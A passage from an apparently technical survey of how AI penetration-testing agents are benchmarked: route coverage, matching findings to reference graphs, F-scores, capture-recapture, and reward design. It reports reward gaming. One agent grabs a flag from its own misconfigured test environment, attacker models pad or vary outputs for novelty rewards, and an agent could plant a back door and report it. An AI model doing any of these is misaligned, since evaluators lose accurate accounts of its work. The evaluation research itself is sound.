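Step coverage avoids most of the counting problem, and an evaluator can calculate its denominator without listing the routes. Ammann and colleagues begin with what the attacker has at the start and repeatedly add whatever the attacker could gain next. They then work backwards from the goal and keep only the steps that lead towards it. They say every remaining step lies on some minimal attack. Under monotonicity, this takes polynomial time. Jha and colleagues' example, which has 5,948 nodes, needs at most 229 nodes in this representation.

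### Breadth and depth

An evaluator who counts steps must decide whether to credit unfinished attacks. An agent that stopped after steps a, b, c and d would have used four of the seven steps, as many as run 2, without reaching the database. The scores above count only steps on completed routes, so this agent would score zero. Crediting the four steps would mix breadth (the range of alternatives an agent finds) and depth (how far it gets along any one of them) in one score.

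Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, RangeBench, measures depth using 287 attack chains, each of which runs through three machines in a line. An agent has to take over the first machine to reach the second, and the second to reach the third. The researchers placed each chain in four networks with different numbers of irrelevant machines, giving 1,148 test networks. The table gives results for agents that knew which flaw each target machine had.

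| Model | Took the first machine | Took all three | Failed after taking the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 24.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

The last column is a share of the runs that took the first machine. Kimi-K3 took the first two machines in 64.2 per cent of all runs, so about as many runs failed between the first and second machines as between the second and third. The agents did much worse with less information. Given only the entry address and the objective, Kimi-K3 completed 15.4 per cent of the chains.

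The experiment does not establish why agents failed later. The later flaws may have been harder to exploit, or the agents may have lost track of what they were doing. Jiang and colleagues say that distinguishing these explanations would require tests in which every agent starts from the same foothold. They ran each model only once on each network, so the ranking of models with similar scores is uncertain.

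Jiang and colleagues also report a score called chain progress, which gives an agent two-thirds of a point for taking two of the three machines. Kimi-K3 averaged 64.6 per cent. The score measures progress along one route rather than coverage of several, so an agent that takes two machines has found no complete route, and one that takes all three has found one. RangeBench has no reference list of alternative routes, so it cannot count any others. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the intended chain is the only one on each network. Their format could represent branching chains, but all their reported experiments use linear ones.

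Depth still affects route coverage, because an agent must complete a route before the evaluator can count it. Suppose an agent on the seven-step network recognises that it could enter through either the web server or the gateway, but keeps losing its connection once it reaches the file server. It may report only bg and score 1/5, the same as an agent that found bg and never looked for another route. An evaluator could tell them apart by separately scoring how far each unfinished attempt got.

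Counting machines can also confuse breadth with depth. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares four attack plans for a Singaporean military cyber exercise, two written by people and two generated by a system that uses language models. The researchers recorded how many machines each plan compromised and the largest number of moves it made from one machine to another after the first foothold. One human plan compromised 28 machines but was one move deep, because it spread to many machines at once from a central position. One generated plan compromised four machines and was three moves deep. Neither number shows how many routes led to the goal. Tung and colleagues remark that existing benchmarks measure whether an attack succeeds but don't evaluate the path it took.

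### Which unit to use

Step coverage is usually the most useful single score for a company that wants to know what to repair. It doesn't inflate the value of minor variations, and an analyst can recombine the steps into routes and check them. The fix-set test is worth adding because it shows whether the missing steps matter.

Whole routes are worth counting when the combination of steps matters in itself, as it does if one step can undo another or if the company wants to check that its alarms detect each complete attack. The network also has to be small enough for the evaluator to list and test the routes.

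Counting non-overlapping routes is more informative about resilience, because an attacker who has two can lose any one step and still reach the goal. Counting route classes makes it easier to compare agents across several networks, where the individual routes differ but the same types of weakness recur. Counting critical assets is better suited to measuring how much an intruder could steal or damage, since five routes to one database still expose only one database.

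## Scoring a run against a reference graph

Two evaluators who choose the same unit, such as whole routes, could still score the same agent differently on the same task and network. One might accept a vaguely worded report that the other rejects, or leave a route out of the reference graph. An evaluator therefore needs a fixed procedure for preparing the reference graph, comparing the agent's report with it, and counting what the agent missed or got wrong.

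### Preparing the reference graph

The evaluator first sets the start, the goal and the scope. On the seven-step network, the agent starts outside with no access and has to reach the customer database. The scope is the set of machines and methods the agent may use. On the payroll network, a rule against contacting staff would exclude the phone call and leave one route. An agent that found only that route would then score 100 per cent instead of 50.

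The evaluator then carries out every reference route on the live network, because a planted flaw may have failed to install or been repaired by a later update. Each route is run in full, from start to goal, because attacks that work separately can fail in combination. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, dos Santos (2026) checked that the planted weaknesses in GOAD (Game of Active Directory), a practice network, were active before testing agents on it, and restored the network to a saved state between runs.

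Some routes work only some of the time. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025), which also used GOAD, notes that one well-known Windows attack often fails and sometimes crashes its target, which can close other routes. Other attacks depend on what users are doing, so GOAD simulates active users in the background. An evaluator should therefore restore the network before checking each route, try unreliable routes several times, and keep the simulated users running throughout.

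### Matching findings to routes

Some agents list each weakness separately, while others write a continuous report that someone has to divide into findings. To score routes, the evaluator needs each finding to include the steps and the access the attacker had before each one.

The evaluator then compares each finding with the reference routes. *LLM-Guided Cyber-Physical Attack Path Identification in Smart Grids* (2026) counts a path as correct only if it has the same nodes in the same order as a reference path. This is easy to automate, but it would reject a correct route if the agent listed the steps in a different order. Comparing the steps without regard to order avoids that problem. An agent's report may also use different names from the reference graph, so a person or a language model has to judge whether the two describe the same steps.

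Suppose an agent on the seven-step network reports five findings.

| Finding | Reference routes it could describe |
|---|---|
| 1. Through the web server and the file server's first weakness | ace |
| 2. Through the web server and the file server | ace, acf |
| 3. From the gateway straight to the database | bg |
| 4. The same attack as finding 3, in different words | bg |
| 5. From the web server straight to the database | None |

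The evaluator should credit each route at most once and use each finding for at most one route. A maximum matching makes as many pairs as possible within those limits. Here it pairs finding 1 with ace, finding 2 with acf, and either finding 3 or finding 4 with bg. If the evaluator instead matched findings one at a time and gave ace to finding 2 first, finding 1 would have no route left. A maximum matching gives the same total whatever the order of the findings.

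The agent therefore gets credit for three routes. It missed bde and bdf, reported bg twice, and made one false report, since no step leads directly from the web server to the database. Recall is the share of reference routes that the agent found, which is 3/5, or 60 per cent. Precision is the share of its reports that were correct, which is 3/4, or 75 per cent, if the evaluator leaves out the duplicate.

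Evaluators often combine the two in an F-score:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, while F0.5 gives precision more weight and so penalises false reports more heavily. The agent in the example has an F1 of 67 per cent and an F0.5 of 71 per cent.

The maximum matching resolves ambiguous findings in the agent's favour. Finding 2 may only have repeated finding 1, in which case the agent found two routes and its recall should be 40 per cent. If finding 2 had named the file server's first weakness, the evaluator would have recognised the duplicate, so the agent gained from being vague. The evaluator can remove this advantage by crediting only findings that identify every step.

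### Describing a route or carrying it out

An evaluator must also decide whether an agent gets credit for describing a route or only for carrying it out. Suppose an agent correctly describes the route bde but can't make step d work. It would get credit for bde only if descriptions count.

Giving credit for describing an attack, even if the agent doesn't carry it out, lets the agent avoid doing damage. The framework that dos Santos tested copies the password record of one unimportant account to show that an attacker could copy every record in the domain. It reports another severe attack as a risk without attempting it. If the evaluator required the full attack, a cautious agent would lose points for behaviour that most clients want.

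However, an agent can also get credit for a good guess. GOAD's makers publish diagrams of its weaknesses, and a model trained on them could describe routes it never found. Happe and Cito searched their logs for signs of this, such as a known password appearing before the agent had discovered it, and found none. But they tested OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, and newer models may have been trained on more material about GOAD.

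A model may also know a lot about attacks without being able to construct a working one. *GARAGE* (2026) uses a language model to judge written attack chains and gives no credit for any step after the first invalid one. A four-step chain with an invalid second step gets 15 of the 60 points for completeness. Open-weight models often scored well on security knowledge but poorly on whether the steps formed a consistent path.

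*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to carry out their attacks. Part of the benchmark lists 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. For each vulnerability, the agent submits a description and a script that exploits it. A program checks whether the attack had the required effect, such as revealing a random string planted in a database. It then checks whether the attack used the same web address as a vulnerability on the list. The second check is necessary because several flaws in an application may reveal the same string.

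The same problem arises with routes. If an agent reads the customer records, the evaluator knows that it completed a route but not which one. Liu and colleagues' tests on internal networks have this limitation because the agent proves that it controls a machine by leaving a file there, which does not show how it got in. To score routes, the evaluator would also have to record the agent's steps or ask for a script that repeats the whole attack on a restored network.

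Requiring a working attack rewards skill at writing and running attack code. An agent that finds five routes but can complete only one gets the same score as an agent that finds and completes a single route. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks reduce false positives but may undercount partial progress and other valid routes.

It is probably best to publish both scores, one for the routes the agent found and one for the routes it completed. The evaluator has already shown that every reference route works, so an exact description of one is useful to a defender even if the agent could not complete it. An intruder gains nothing from that description until somebody carries out the route. A large gap between the two scores would show that the agent is better at finding routes than at using them.

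### How EthiBench scores findings

EthiBench applies most of this procedure to vulnerabilities instead of routes. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) lists 108 vulnerabilities in three deliberately insecure web applications: 60 in vuln-bank, 28 in paygoat and 20 in xben-090. Security researchers compiled the list from the applications' published flaws, repeated experiments and their own analysis.

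Each entry describes one vulnerability. Conde and colleagues explain that the description must be specific enough for the evaluator to distinguish that vulnerability from others of the same type, but general enough to credit an agent that found it in a different way.

They tested two open-source penetration-testing frameworks, Strix and PentAGI, with four language models each. They also tested the coding agent Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of the nine setups attacked each application three times, with a fresh installation every time. The agent received only the web address and an instruction to find and exploit all vulnerabilities. Strix and Claude Code produced lists of findings. PentAGI wrote a report, so one language model extracted findings from it and another checked them against the text. Any errors from this extra stage would affect only PentAGI's score.

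A language model, GPT-5.4 Mini, then compared each finding with the entries for that application, using the agent's description and steps for reproducing the attack. It could match a finding to several entries, so the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, produced the final one-to-one assignment. Agents had instructions to exploit what they found, but this procedure gives credit for the description, and nobody repeats the attack to check it.

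To test the matching, Conde and colleagues compared it with the judgment of security researchers on 50 findings, half of them correct and half false. GPT-5.4 Mini misclassified about one on average, by calling a correct finding a duplicate. This is encouraging, but one error in 50 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10 per cent. The 25 correct findings matched 25 different entries, so the sample contained no real duplicates, and the test couldn't measure how often the procedure would mistake a duplicate for a new discovery.

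No setup found all the known vulnerabilities in a single run. The table compares the four setups with the highest F1, averaged over three runs. Conde and colleagues give Claude Code's precision as 81.24 per cent and report how far the setups differed on each score. The other precision figures follow from those differences. The recall figures are estimates that best fit the reported differences in F1.

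| Setup | Precision | Recall (estimated) | F1 compared with Claude Code | F0.5 compared with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 45% | – | – |
| PentAGI, Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 43% | 4.4 points lower | 7.8 points lower |
| PentAGI, GPT-5.4 | 82% | 30% | 14.5 points lower | 9.5 points lower |
| Strix, Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 26% | 16.8 points lower | 7.5 points lower |

Strix made few false reports but missed about three-quarters of the vulnerabilities. It came last of the four on F1 but second on F0.5, narrowly ahead of PentAGI with the same model. A company with little time to check reports might prefer Strix, while one that wants to find as many weaknesses as possible would do better with Claude Code. Claude Code also produced relatively many duplicates. EthiBench counts these separately, so they do not lower Claude Code's precision, but the client still has to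 read them.

With only three runs per setup, some of these differences could be due to chance. PentAGI's F1 was 12.35 points higher than Strix's when both used Sonnet, but the p-value was 0.0577, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Conde and colleagues argue that the difference still matters because it is large compared with the variation between runs (Cohen's d = 2.168). Their argument is reasonable, but three runs also give a poor estimate of that variation. More runs on the same applications would not show whether the ranking holds on others.

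EthiBench also gives points for severity, based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10. An agent gets 50 points for a vulnerability rated 9 or above, 30 for one rated 7 to 8.9, 15 for one rated 4 to 6.9, and 3 for one rated 0.1 to 3.9. PentAGI had the highest severity score, although Claude Code had the best F-scores. Because severity points rate each flaw separately, they have the same weakness for an evaluator interested in routes that Ngo criticises in ranked lists.

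The application xben-090 comes from a capture-the-flag benchmark. Ethiack, the company behind EthiBench, says in *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One* that flag-based scoring misses 18 of the application's 20 listed vulnerabilities. An agent that captured the flag and reported only the other two would pass the original benchmark's test, but its recall for this application on EthiBench would be 10 per cent.

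Ethiack sells automated penetration testing, and five of the paper's six authors work there. A company whose product reports many vulnerabilities benefits if buyers judge products by how many they report. The paper leaves out Ethiack's agent, Hackian, but the company's website ranks it first, with an F1 score 12.28 points above Claude Code's when both used the same model. Ethiack admits readers should distrust such a claim, and has published its procedure, targets and answer key so others can check the result.

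### What would have to change to score routes

EthiBench cannot show whether the vulnerabilities an agent found form a route. Suppose an evaluator used it on the seven-step network and treated each step as a vulnerability. An agent that reported a, c and d would score 3/7 without having found a route to the database. An agent that reported b and g would score only 2/7, despite having found a complete route.

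To adapt EthiBench, an evaluator would first need a target with a goal and several confirmed routes to it. The answer key would have to list what each step requires and what the agent gains from it. The agents' reports would need the same information so that the evaluator could tell whether two steps follow one another or are alternatives.

The evaluator would also need to match in two stages, first matching the steps in each finding and then checking whether those steps together form a reference route. The one-to-one rule should apply only to the second stage, since routes can share steps. An agent that has found both ace and acf needs credit for a in each. A real vulnerability that lies on no route to the goal should count neither as a discovery nor as a false report.

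Small matching errors would matter more for complete routes than for individual steps. If the matcher misjudged 2 per cent of steps independently, it would make at least one mistake on about 6 per cent of three-step routes. Experts would therefore have to check a sample of complete routes as well as individual steps.

A search of published work up to October 2026 found no benchmark that scores AI agents on the share of viable routes they find in a reference graph. Other benchmarks are plentiful, and *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares 19. One likely reason for the gap is that test designers often plan a single solution. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) notes that capture-the-flag challenges are designed to be solvable by one attack path, whereas a real system may require a broad search.

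The closest published evaluation, by dos Santos, scores agents on 14 categories of attack technique and seven multi-step chains. The agents attacked GOAD, a network of five machines in three domains (groups of accounts and computers under common administration), starting with an ordinary user's password. With dos Santos's own framework, NeuroSploit, nine language models achieved 96 to 100 per cent technique coverage. Only three of the nine were also tested without it, and they achieved 21 to 54 per cent and made 3.2 times as many false reports.

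Technique coverage is closer to counting types of route than individual routes, since an agent could use the same technique on several routes. The seven chains are also NeuroSploit's own prepared plans, and one of them combines the techniques of the other six. Completing them shows that the framework can carry out attacks its designer planned for, but not what share of GOAD's routes it found. To measure that share, an independent evaluator would first have to list the routes, which is difficult on GOAD.

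### When the reference graph is incomplete

GOAD's makers publish a diagram of its attack routes, but they keep adding weaknesses. Happe and Cito concluded that the diagram did not contain every potential route and so was unsuitable as a baseline. Instead, professional penetration testers read the logs of each run and counted the accounts the agent had taken over and the leads it had noticed but not followed up. These leads show where an agent gave up too early, but their number depends on what the agent noticed, so it can't serve as the total in a coverage score.

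An incomplete graph can change which agent appears better. Suppose the evaluator overlooked bg, so the reference graph for the seven-step network contains only four routes. One agent reports ace and acf and scores 2/4. Another reports ace and bg and scores 1/4, and its report of bg is counted as false. With the complete graph, both would score 2/5 with no false reports. Finding bg is also more valuable than finding acf, because bg shares no steps with ace.

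Building the graph automatically doesn't yet solve this problem. The graphs that Stevanovic and Wachter generated with MulVAL contained, on average, only about half of the vulnerability classes that the challenges required. The paths contained every required class in 28 of the 54 challenges, some in two, and none in the other 24. If an evaluator used these graphs as answer keys, an agent that found the known solution to any of those 24 challenges (44 per cent of the total) would appear to have made a false report, because the graph would have no suitable entry for it.

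Stevanovic and Wachter suggest several causes. The scanners may miss a flaw, the software may translate their results incorrectly, or MulVAL may lack a rule for that type of attack. MulVAL's rules may also permit paths unrelated to the known solution. Even so, they warn against removing every path that does not match the known solution, because that could prevent an agent from trying other attacks that would succeed.

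Liu and colleagues found that agents discover real vulnerabilities missing from a carefully prepared list. Some were already publicly known, and others were previously unknown. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a widely used program for generating images and other media. The flaw could let an attacker write files where they shouldn't be able to. Liu and colleagues checked such findings by hand and left them out of the main score. This keeps the comparison between agents consistent, but an agent gets no credit in that score for what may be its most impressive discovery.

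### Reviewing and pooling findings

The most direct remedy is for experts to examine findings that match nothing in the reference and add the real ones. Conde and colleagues recommend reviewing new kinds of unmatched findings periodically, not after every experiment, and then rescoring earlier runs automatically. They also advise experts to recheck reference entries that repeatedly match several findings, because their wording may be too vague.

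Rescoring matters because a larger reference lowers the recall of any agent that did not find the new items. An agent that found 12 of 20 listed routes has a recall of 60 per cent. If experts later add five routes that it missed, its recall falls to 48 per cent, though it found the same 12 routes. Evaluators should therefore state which version of the reference they used and compare only scores based on the same version.

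Pooling extends this review to every available agent. The evaluator checks all their findings and adds the real ones to the reference. Agents with different models and tools are likely to miss different things, so the pool should be more complete than any one agent's report. Findings from human testers would help for the same reason.

A pooled reference may put later agents at a disadvantage. It already includes every real finding from the agents in the pool, but a new agent's unusual findings will look false until somebody reviews them. The evaluator can avoid this by reviewing the new agent's unmatched findings before publishing its score. This review still won't reveal a route that every agent and human tester missed.

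### Estimating how many routes nobody found

Capture-recapture can estimate the number of missing routes. Ecologists developed the method to count animals without catching all of them. They mark and release the animals they catch, then check how many in a second catch carry marks.

Suppose one run finds 12 routes, a second finds 10, and six routes appear in both. The second run found half of the first run's routes. If it also found half of all the routes, then its 10 routes are half of the total, which is 20. In general, if the runs find n₁ and n₂ routes and have m in common, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. Together, the two runs found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different routes, so about four remain undiscovered.

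This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that every route is equally easy to find. If both runs tend to find the same easy routes, their results will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. With nine shared routes instead of six, the same formula gives a total of about 13. The two runs would have found 13 different routes between them, so the evaluator might conclude that almost no routes were missing.

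Runs of the same agent are often far from independent. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) examined 400 attacks by four models on one target. All of Claude's successful runs followed the same path for their first nine rounds and diverged mainly after the break-in, but GPT-4o-mini produced 98 different sequences of attack phases in 100 runs. The models ran with different randomness settings, so the figures do not show which is naturally more varied, and different sequences may still follow the same route. Ethiack reports that 75 per cent of the vulnerabilities PentAGI found with Sonnet on xben-090 appeared in all three runs.

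AgentCyberRange lists 110 web vulnerabilities, which gives a known minimum total for testing the formula. In three runs without hints, GPT-5.5 found an average of 17.7 of them. It found 31 different ones altogether, 17 of them in at least two runs. Any two runs therefore had nine vulnerabilities in common on average, so the formula gives a total of about 35. An evaluator without the list might have concluded that the three runs had found nearly 90 per cent of the vulnerabilities, when they had found 28 per cent of those on the list.

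Such a large error probably has more than one cause. Some vulnerabilities were much harder to find than others. GPT-5.5 found 35 per cent of those two interactions from the application's entry page, but only 11 per cent of those six interactions away. If an agent has almost no chance of finding a vulnerability, repeated runs provide almost no evidence that it exists. The formula then estimates roughly how many vulnerabilities the agent has a realistic chance of finding, which may be far fewer than the application contains.

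Combining runs from different agents should give a better estimate, provided the agents don't all overlook the same routes. Matching errors can make the estimate too high. If the evaluator failed to match two of the six shared routes in the first example, the formula would give 30 routes instead of 20. False reports that appear in only one run also make the estimate too high.

After checking the findings and the matches, an evaluator can use the estimate as a rough minimum of the number of routes. If the reference graph contains 16 routes and the estimate is 20, the evaluator has reason to look for more. An estimate of 16 would not prove that the graph was complete.

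## How the objective given to an agent shapes its search

An agent's report may omit some routes because the agent never looked for them. An agent that only has to reach the customer database has no reason to look for a second way in once it has the data. Its route coverage may therefore depend as much on its objective as on its skill.

### One cheap route

The effect is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where the objective is a formula. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns which actions lead to the highest total. Schwartz (2018), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, was among the first to apply this method to penetration testing. Schwartz and Hanna Kurniawati, who supervised the thesis, released the work as a paper in 2019. The agents attacked simulated networks and received this reward for each action:

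reward = value of any machine newly taken over − cost of the action

In the main experiments, each network had 16 machines. Two held sensitive documents and were worth 10 points each. Every scan or attack subtracted one point, and a run ended when the agent had taken over both sensitive machines or used 500 actions.

An agent had to take over at least three machines to get both sets of documents, so the highest possible score was 20 − 3 = 17. After two minutes of training on a laptop, the best runs scored between 15 and 17. An agent that scored 17 took three actions and scanned nothing, because it had learned during training which attacks would work on that network. On the easiest network, an agent that chose its actions at random reached both machines that held the documents in 97 per cent of runs, while one of the trained agents did so in only 90 per cent. But the random agent's best score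 there was −49, so it needed at least 69 actions.

Suppose an agent trains on the seven-step network, where it gets 10 points for reaching the database and loses one point per step. Route bg scores 8 points and each of the other routes scores 7, so the agent learns bg. If it then went back and completed ace, it would lose three more points and gain none, because it already had the database, and its total would fall to 5. Under Schwartz's rules it couldn't do this anyway, because the run ends at the goal. The agent may reach the database by several routes while experimenting in training, but afterwards it mostly repeats the highest-scoring one.

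Changing the cost of actions changes which route the agent learns. Schwartz notes that this cost could represent time, money or the risk of detection. If g cost three points because it was likely to set off an alarm, bg would earn only 6, and the agent would learn one of the longer routes instead, but still only one. This is a reasonable way to imitate an intruder but a poor way to train an agent that should report all of a company's open routes.

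### Paying for each new discovery

The alternative is to reward an agent the first time it finds each item. Suppose an agent on the seven-step network starts each attempt from outside and again loses one point per step. When it completes a route, it now earns three points for each step that was not on an earlier completed route.

| Attempt | Route | New steps | Reward | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
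| 1 | ace | a, c, e | 9 | 3 | +6 |
| 2 | bdf | b, d, f | 9 | 3 | +6 |
| 3 | bg | g | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 4 | acf | None | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 5 | bde | None | 0 | 3 | −3 |

The agent does best if it stops after the third attempt, when it has used all seven steps. An analyst could then work out the other two routes by recombining the steps, so the company loses little if the agent stops there.

A reward like this has diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. If f(A) is the reward for a set of routes A, and B contains every route in A and possibly others, then adding a further route r gains at least as much in the smaller set:

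f(A ∪ {r}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {r}) − f(B)

For example, bg adds two new steps to a report that contains only ace, but only one to a report that also contains bdf.

In the table, the agent can choose which route to find next. A real agent may instead repeat a route it already knows, and this becomes more likely as it finds more routes. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for each new route and loses three points for each attempt, which leads to one of the five routes at random. After four routes, the next attempt has a one-in-five chance of finding the last one. The expected reward is two points, less than the three points lost, so the agent should stop. To keep the agent looking, an evaluator would have to offer more than 15 points for the fifth route.

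### Variants and padded reports

An agent can collect rewards for new items without finding anything useful. Researchers have met this problem in a related field, training one language model to write prompts that make another misbehave. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewarded prompts that differed from earlier ones, and the attacking model could raise its score by adding arbitrary text. The researchers therefore reduced the reward for long prompts by up to half. They also multiplied the scores for success, novelty and length, which leaves almost no reward for a highly original prompt that achieves nothing. Adding the scores could still give such a prompt a good reward.

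A penetration-testing agent could make trivial changes in the same way, for example by running an extra scan before an attack it has already used. The remedy is to reward something that such changes don't affect. In the earlier ten-stage example, an agent could collect 1,024 rewards if each whole route counted, but only 20 if each step counted. It would also help to use the CVE Program's test, which counts flaws separately if they can be fixed independently.

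Padding is a different problem. An agent that earns a point for every correct finding, and loses nothing for a false one, does best to report every suspicion it has. Suppose the evaluator instead subtracts λ points for each false finding. If the agent thinks a finding has probability p of being correct, it gains on average by reporting it only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the agent should report findings that are more likely than not to be correct. With λ = 3, it should report only those it gives at least a 75 per cent chance of being correct. A heavy penalty therefore also makes the agent withhold some real weaknesses. Duplicates should earn nothing. Where possible, the evaluator should check a finding by repeating the attack on a restored copy of the network. This also catches an agent that opens a back door and then reports it as a weakness.

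Training an attacker only to succeed may narrow the range of attacks it tries. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites earlier findings that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make a model's outputs less varied as a reason to track the range of attacks alongside their success rate.

### Training agents to behave differently

Yang and Liu (2022), in *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing*, argued that agents trained on a single reward behave monotonously, while defenders need to train against varied attacks. Their agent, CLAP, has two rewards. The first is for taking over target machines, minus a small penalty for each action, and the second is for each machine on which it gains privileged access. An agent weighted towards the first reward will head straight for the target, while more weight on the second will make it spread through the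 network.

The obvious way to combine two rewards is to take a weighted sum, but this can overlook good compromises. Suppose one agent scores 10 for speed and 0 for breadth, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. With equal weights of one half, the first two score 5 and the third scores 4. Changing the weights doesn't help the third agent, because one of the specialists always scores at least 5. Yang and Liu instead use the Chebyshev metric, which measures an agent's largest weighted shortfall from an ideal:

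shortfall = max over i of wᵢ × |Vᵢ − zᵢ|

Here Vᵢ is the agent's score on objective i, wᵢ is the weight of that objective, and zᵢ is a target set slightly above the best score so far. If the target is 10 on both objectives, each specialist has a shortfall of 5, while the third agent's is only 3. A developer can vary the weights to produce agents that make different compromises.

CLAP also receives a curiosity bonus, because most actions on a large computer network earn no reward and the agent would otherwise have little to learn from. One neural network with fixed random settings turns each situation into a set of numbers, and a second learns to predict them. The bonus grows with the prediction error, which is larger in unfamiliar situations. The bonus shrinks as a situation becomes familiar, so it too has diminishing returns.

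The third component, a coverage mask, records which actions the agent has already taken and shifts its attention to others. Yang and Liu compare this to a human tester who breaks into a new part of a network and concentrates on what is there. Because the mask tracks actions rather than routes, it won't necessarily improve route coverage. It may even discourage an agent from looking for a second way into a machine it already controls.

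Yang and Liu tested CLAP on NASim, the simulator that grew out of Schwartz's work, using networks of 8, 16 and 23 machines. All the methods tested learned the best strategy on the 8-machine network. On the 16-machine network, a standard method failed to learn and an improved version became unstable. CLAP remained stable there, although some rivals learned faster. On a modified version of CAGE, a more complex simulator, a rival method soon settled on a mediocre strategy, while CLAP kept improving.

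Yang and Liu tested behavioural diversity in a separate experiment on CAGE. Agents trained with the Chebyshev metric achieved better trade-offs between reaching the target in few actions and gaining many accesses than agents trained with a weighted sum. This is evidence that the reward affects how an agent behaves, but it doesn't show that any agent found more routes, because Yang and Liu counted actions and accesses. Two agents with different trade-offs could still use overlapping routes.

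Yang, Chen and colleagues report in *Behaviour-diverse automatic penetration testing* that a later version of CLAP handles much larger networks, with up to 500 machines, and uses nearly 35 per cent fewer attack operations than earlier methods. An agent could gain this efficiency with either broad or narrow coverage.

Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze (2025), in *Bounty Hunter*, take a simpler approach to variety. They observe that automated attack tools generally repeat the same sequence, which defenders can easily recognise after practising against it once. Their planner gives each available action a reward and then chooses partly at random, so the attack path varies between runs. A user who needs an exact repeat, for example to compare two security products, can fix the random seed. The purpose is to vary the exercise, so the planner doesn't need to seek out routes it hasn't used before.

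### What keeps a language-model agent working

A language-model agent usually receives no numerical reward while attacking a network. The evaluator sets the agent's objective through the prompt, the rule that ends the run, and any signal of success. These can conflict. An evaluator may ask for every vulnerability in the prompt, as in EthiBench, but if the framework ends the run at the first flag, the agent can't find a second route.

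Early agents often needed a person to keep them moving. *PentestGPT* (2023) reported that language models tended to neglect other possible points of attack found in earlier tests. When Huang and Zhu tested GPT-4 and the PentestGPT framework a year later, both sometimes stopped after exploiting one vulnerability, or kept repeating a failed attempt, until a human operator told them to move on.

Giving agents a flag to find pushes them to keep working after partial progress, according to Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*. The paper describes tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten web challenges based on real security failures. The models solved nine. The testers observed that without a flag, agents tended to report false positives, exaggerate minor findings, and struggle to recognise which accesses mattered.

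This observation by experienced testers is plausible, but they don't report measurements comparing the same agents with and without flags. Even their less directed test used flags. In that test, the agents received the domain that hosted all the challenges and had to decide where to look. They solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The testers say the agents jumped between sites and were less likely to pursue promising leads in depth. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may manage their effort better.

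The information in a prompt can also narrow the search. In a real investigation, Wiz Research and Irregular gave an agent three web directories that an initial scan had found. The agent searched only those directories, making about 500 tool calls over an hour, and found nothing. A human investigator ran a wider scan and found the exposed system in about five minutes. The agent had treated its starting information as the limits of the task, although nobody had told it to ignore the rest of the site.

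An agent told to find a flag has a reason to keep trying until it finds it, and then to stop. It can also find the flag without doing the intended task. In one challenge, an agent that had run out of ideas explored its own test environment, found the flag in a misconfigured database, and submitted it. This met the scoring program's definition of success, although the agent had not exploited the website.

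An evaluator could keep the benefits of a clear signal by planting a different string behind each weakness. On the seven-step network, e might reveal one string and f another. The evaluator would state in the prompt that there may be more than one string, without giving the number, and would let the run continue after the agent finds the first. The agent would then have a reason to keep searching, and a program could still check each discovery.

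In *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks*, Cobalt, which sells penetration tests by people and by AI agents, describes tuning its agents to capture flags. It says they captured 103 of 104 flags on XBEN, the benchmark that supplied one of EthiBench's three applications, but only after it changed their "win conditions". It also adjusted their prompts and specialisations to suit XBEN and several well-known practice applications. Cobalt says the agents got worse at testing real applications as their benchmark scores rose, so it shelved that version.

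If this is accurate, it supports the idea that giving an agent a goal to reach can make it less useful to defenders. But Cobalt doesn't say how much worse the agents became or exactly how it changed the win conditions. The agents may instead have become too specialised in the practice applications, which could have happened with any objective. Cobalt also benefits if customers distrust benchmarks and prefer its combination of AI agents and human testers.

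### Closing each route in turn

Sequential blocking measures how many routes an agent can find while giving it one clear goal. The evaluator runs the agent until it reaches the goal, records the route, and blocks one step of that route. The evaluator then restores the rest of the network and runs the agent again with the same prompt and budget. The evaluator repeats this until no route remains or the agent fails. The score is the number of times the agent reached the goal.

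Once the agent succeeds by one route, closing a step in that route means its next success must use a new one. The agent therefore never has to decide whether a second route is worth finding, and it can't improve its score by writing a longer report. The weakness of this method is that closing one step usually closes other routes too, including some the agent might have found.

The choice of step makes a large difference. The table shows how many routes an agent would find on the seven-step network under three rules, if it always found a route when one remained.

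| Which step the evaluator closes | Example | Routes found |
|---|---|---|
| The first step | Finds ace, loses a; finds bg, loses b | 2 |
| The last step | Finds ace, loses e; finds acf, loses f; finds bg, loses g | 3 |
| The step on the fewest remaining routes | Finds ace, loses e; finds acf, loses a; finds bdf, loses d; finds bg | 4 |

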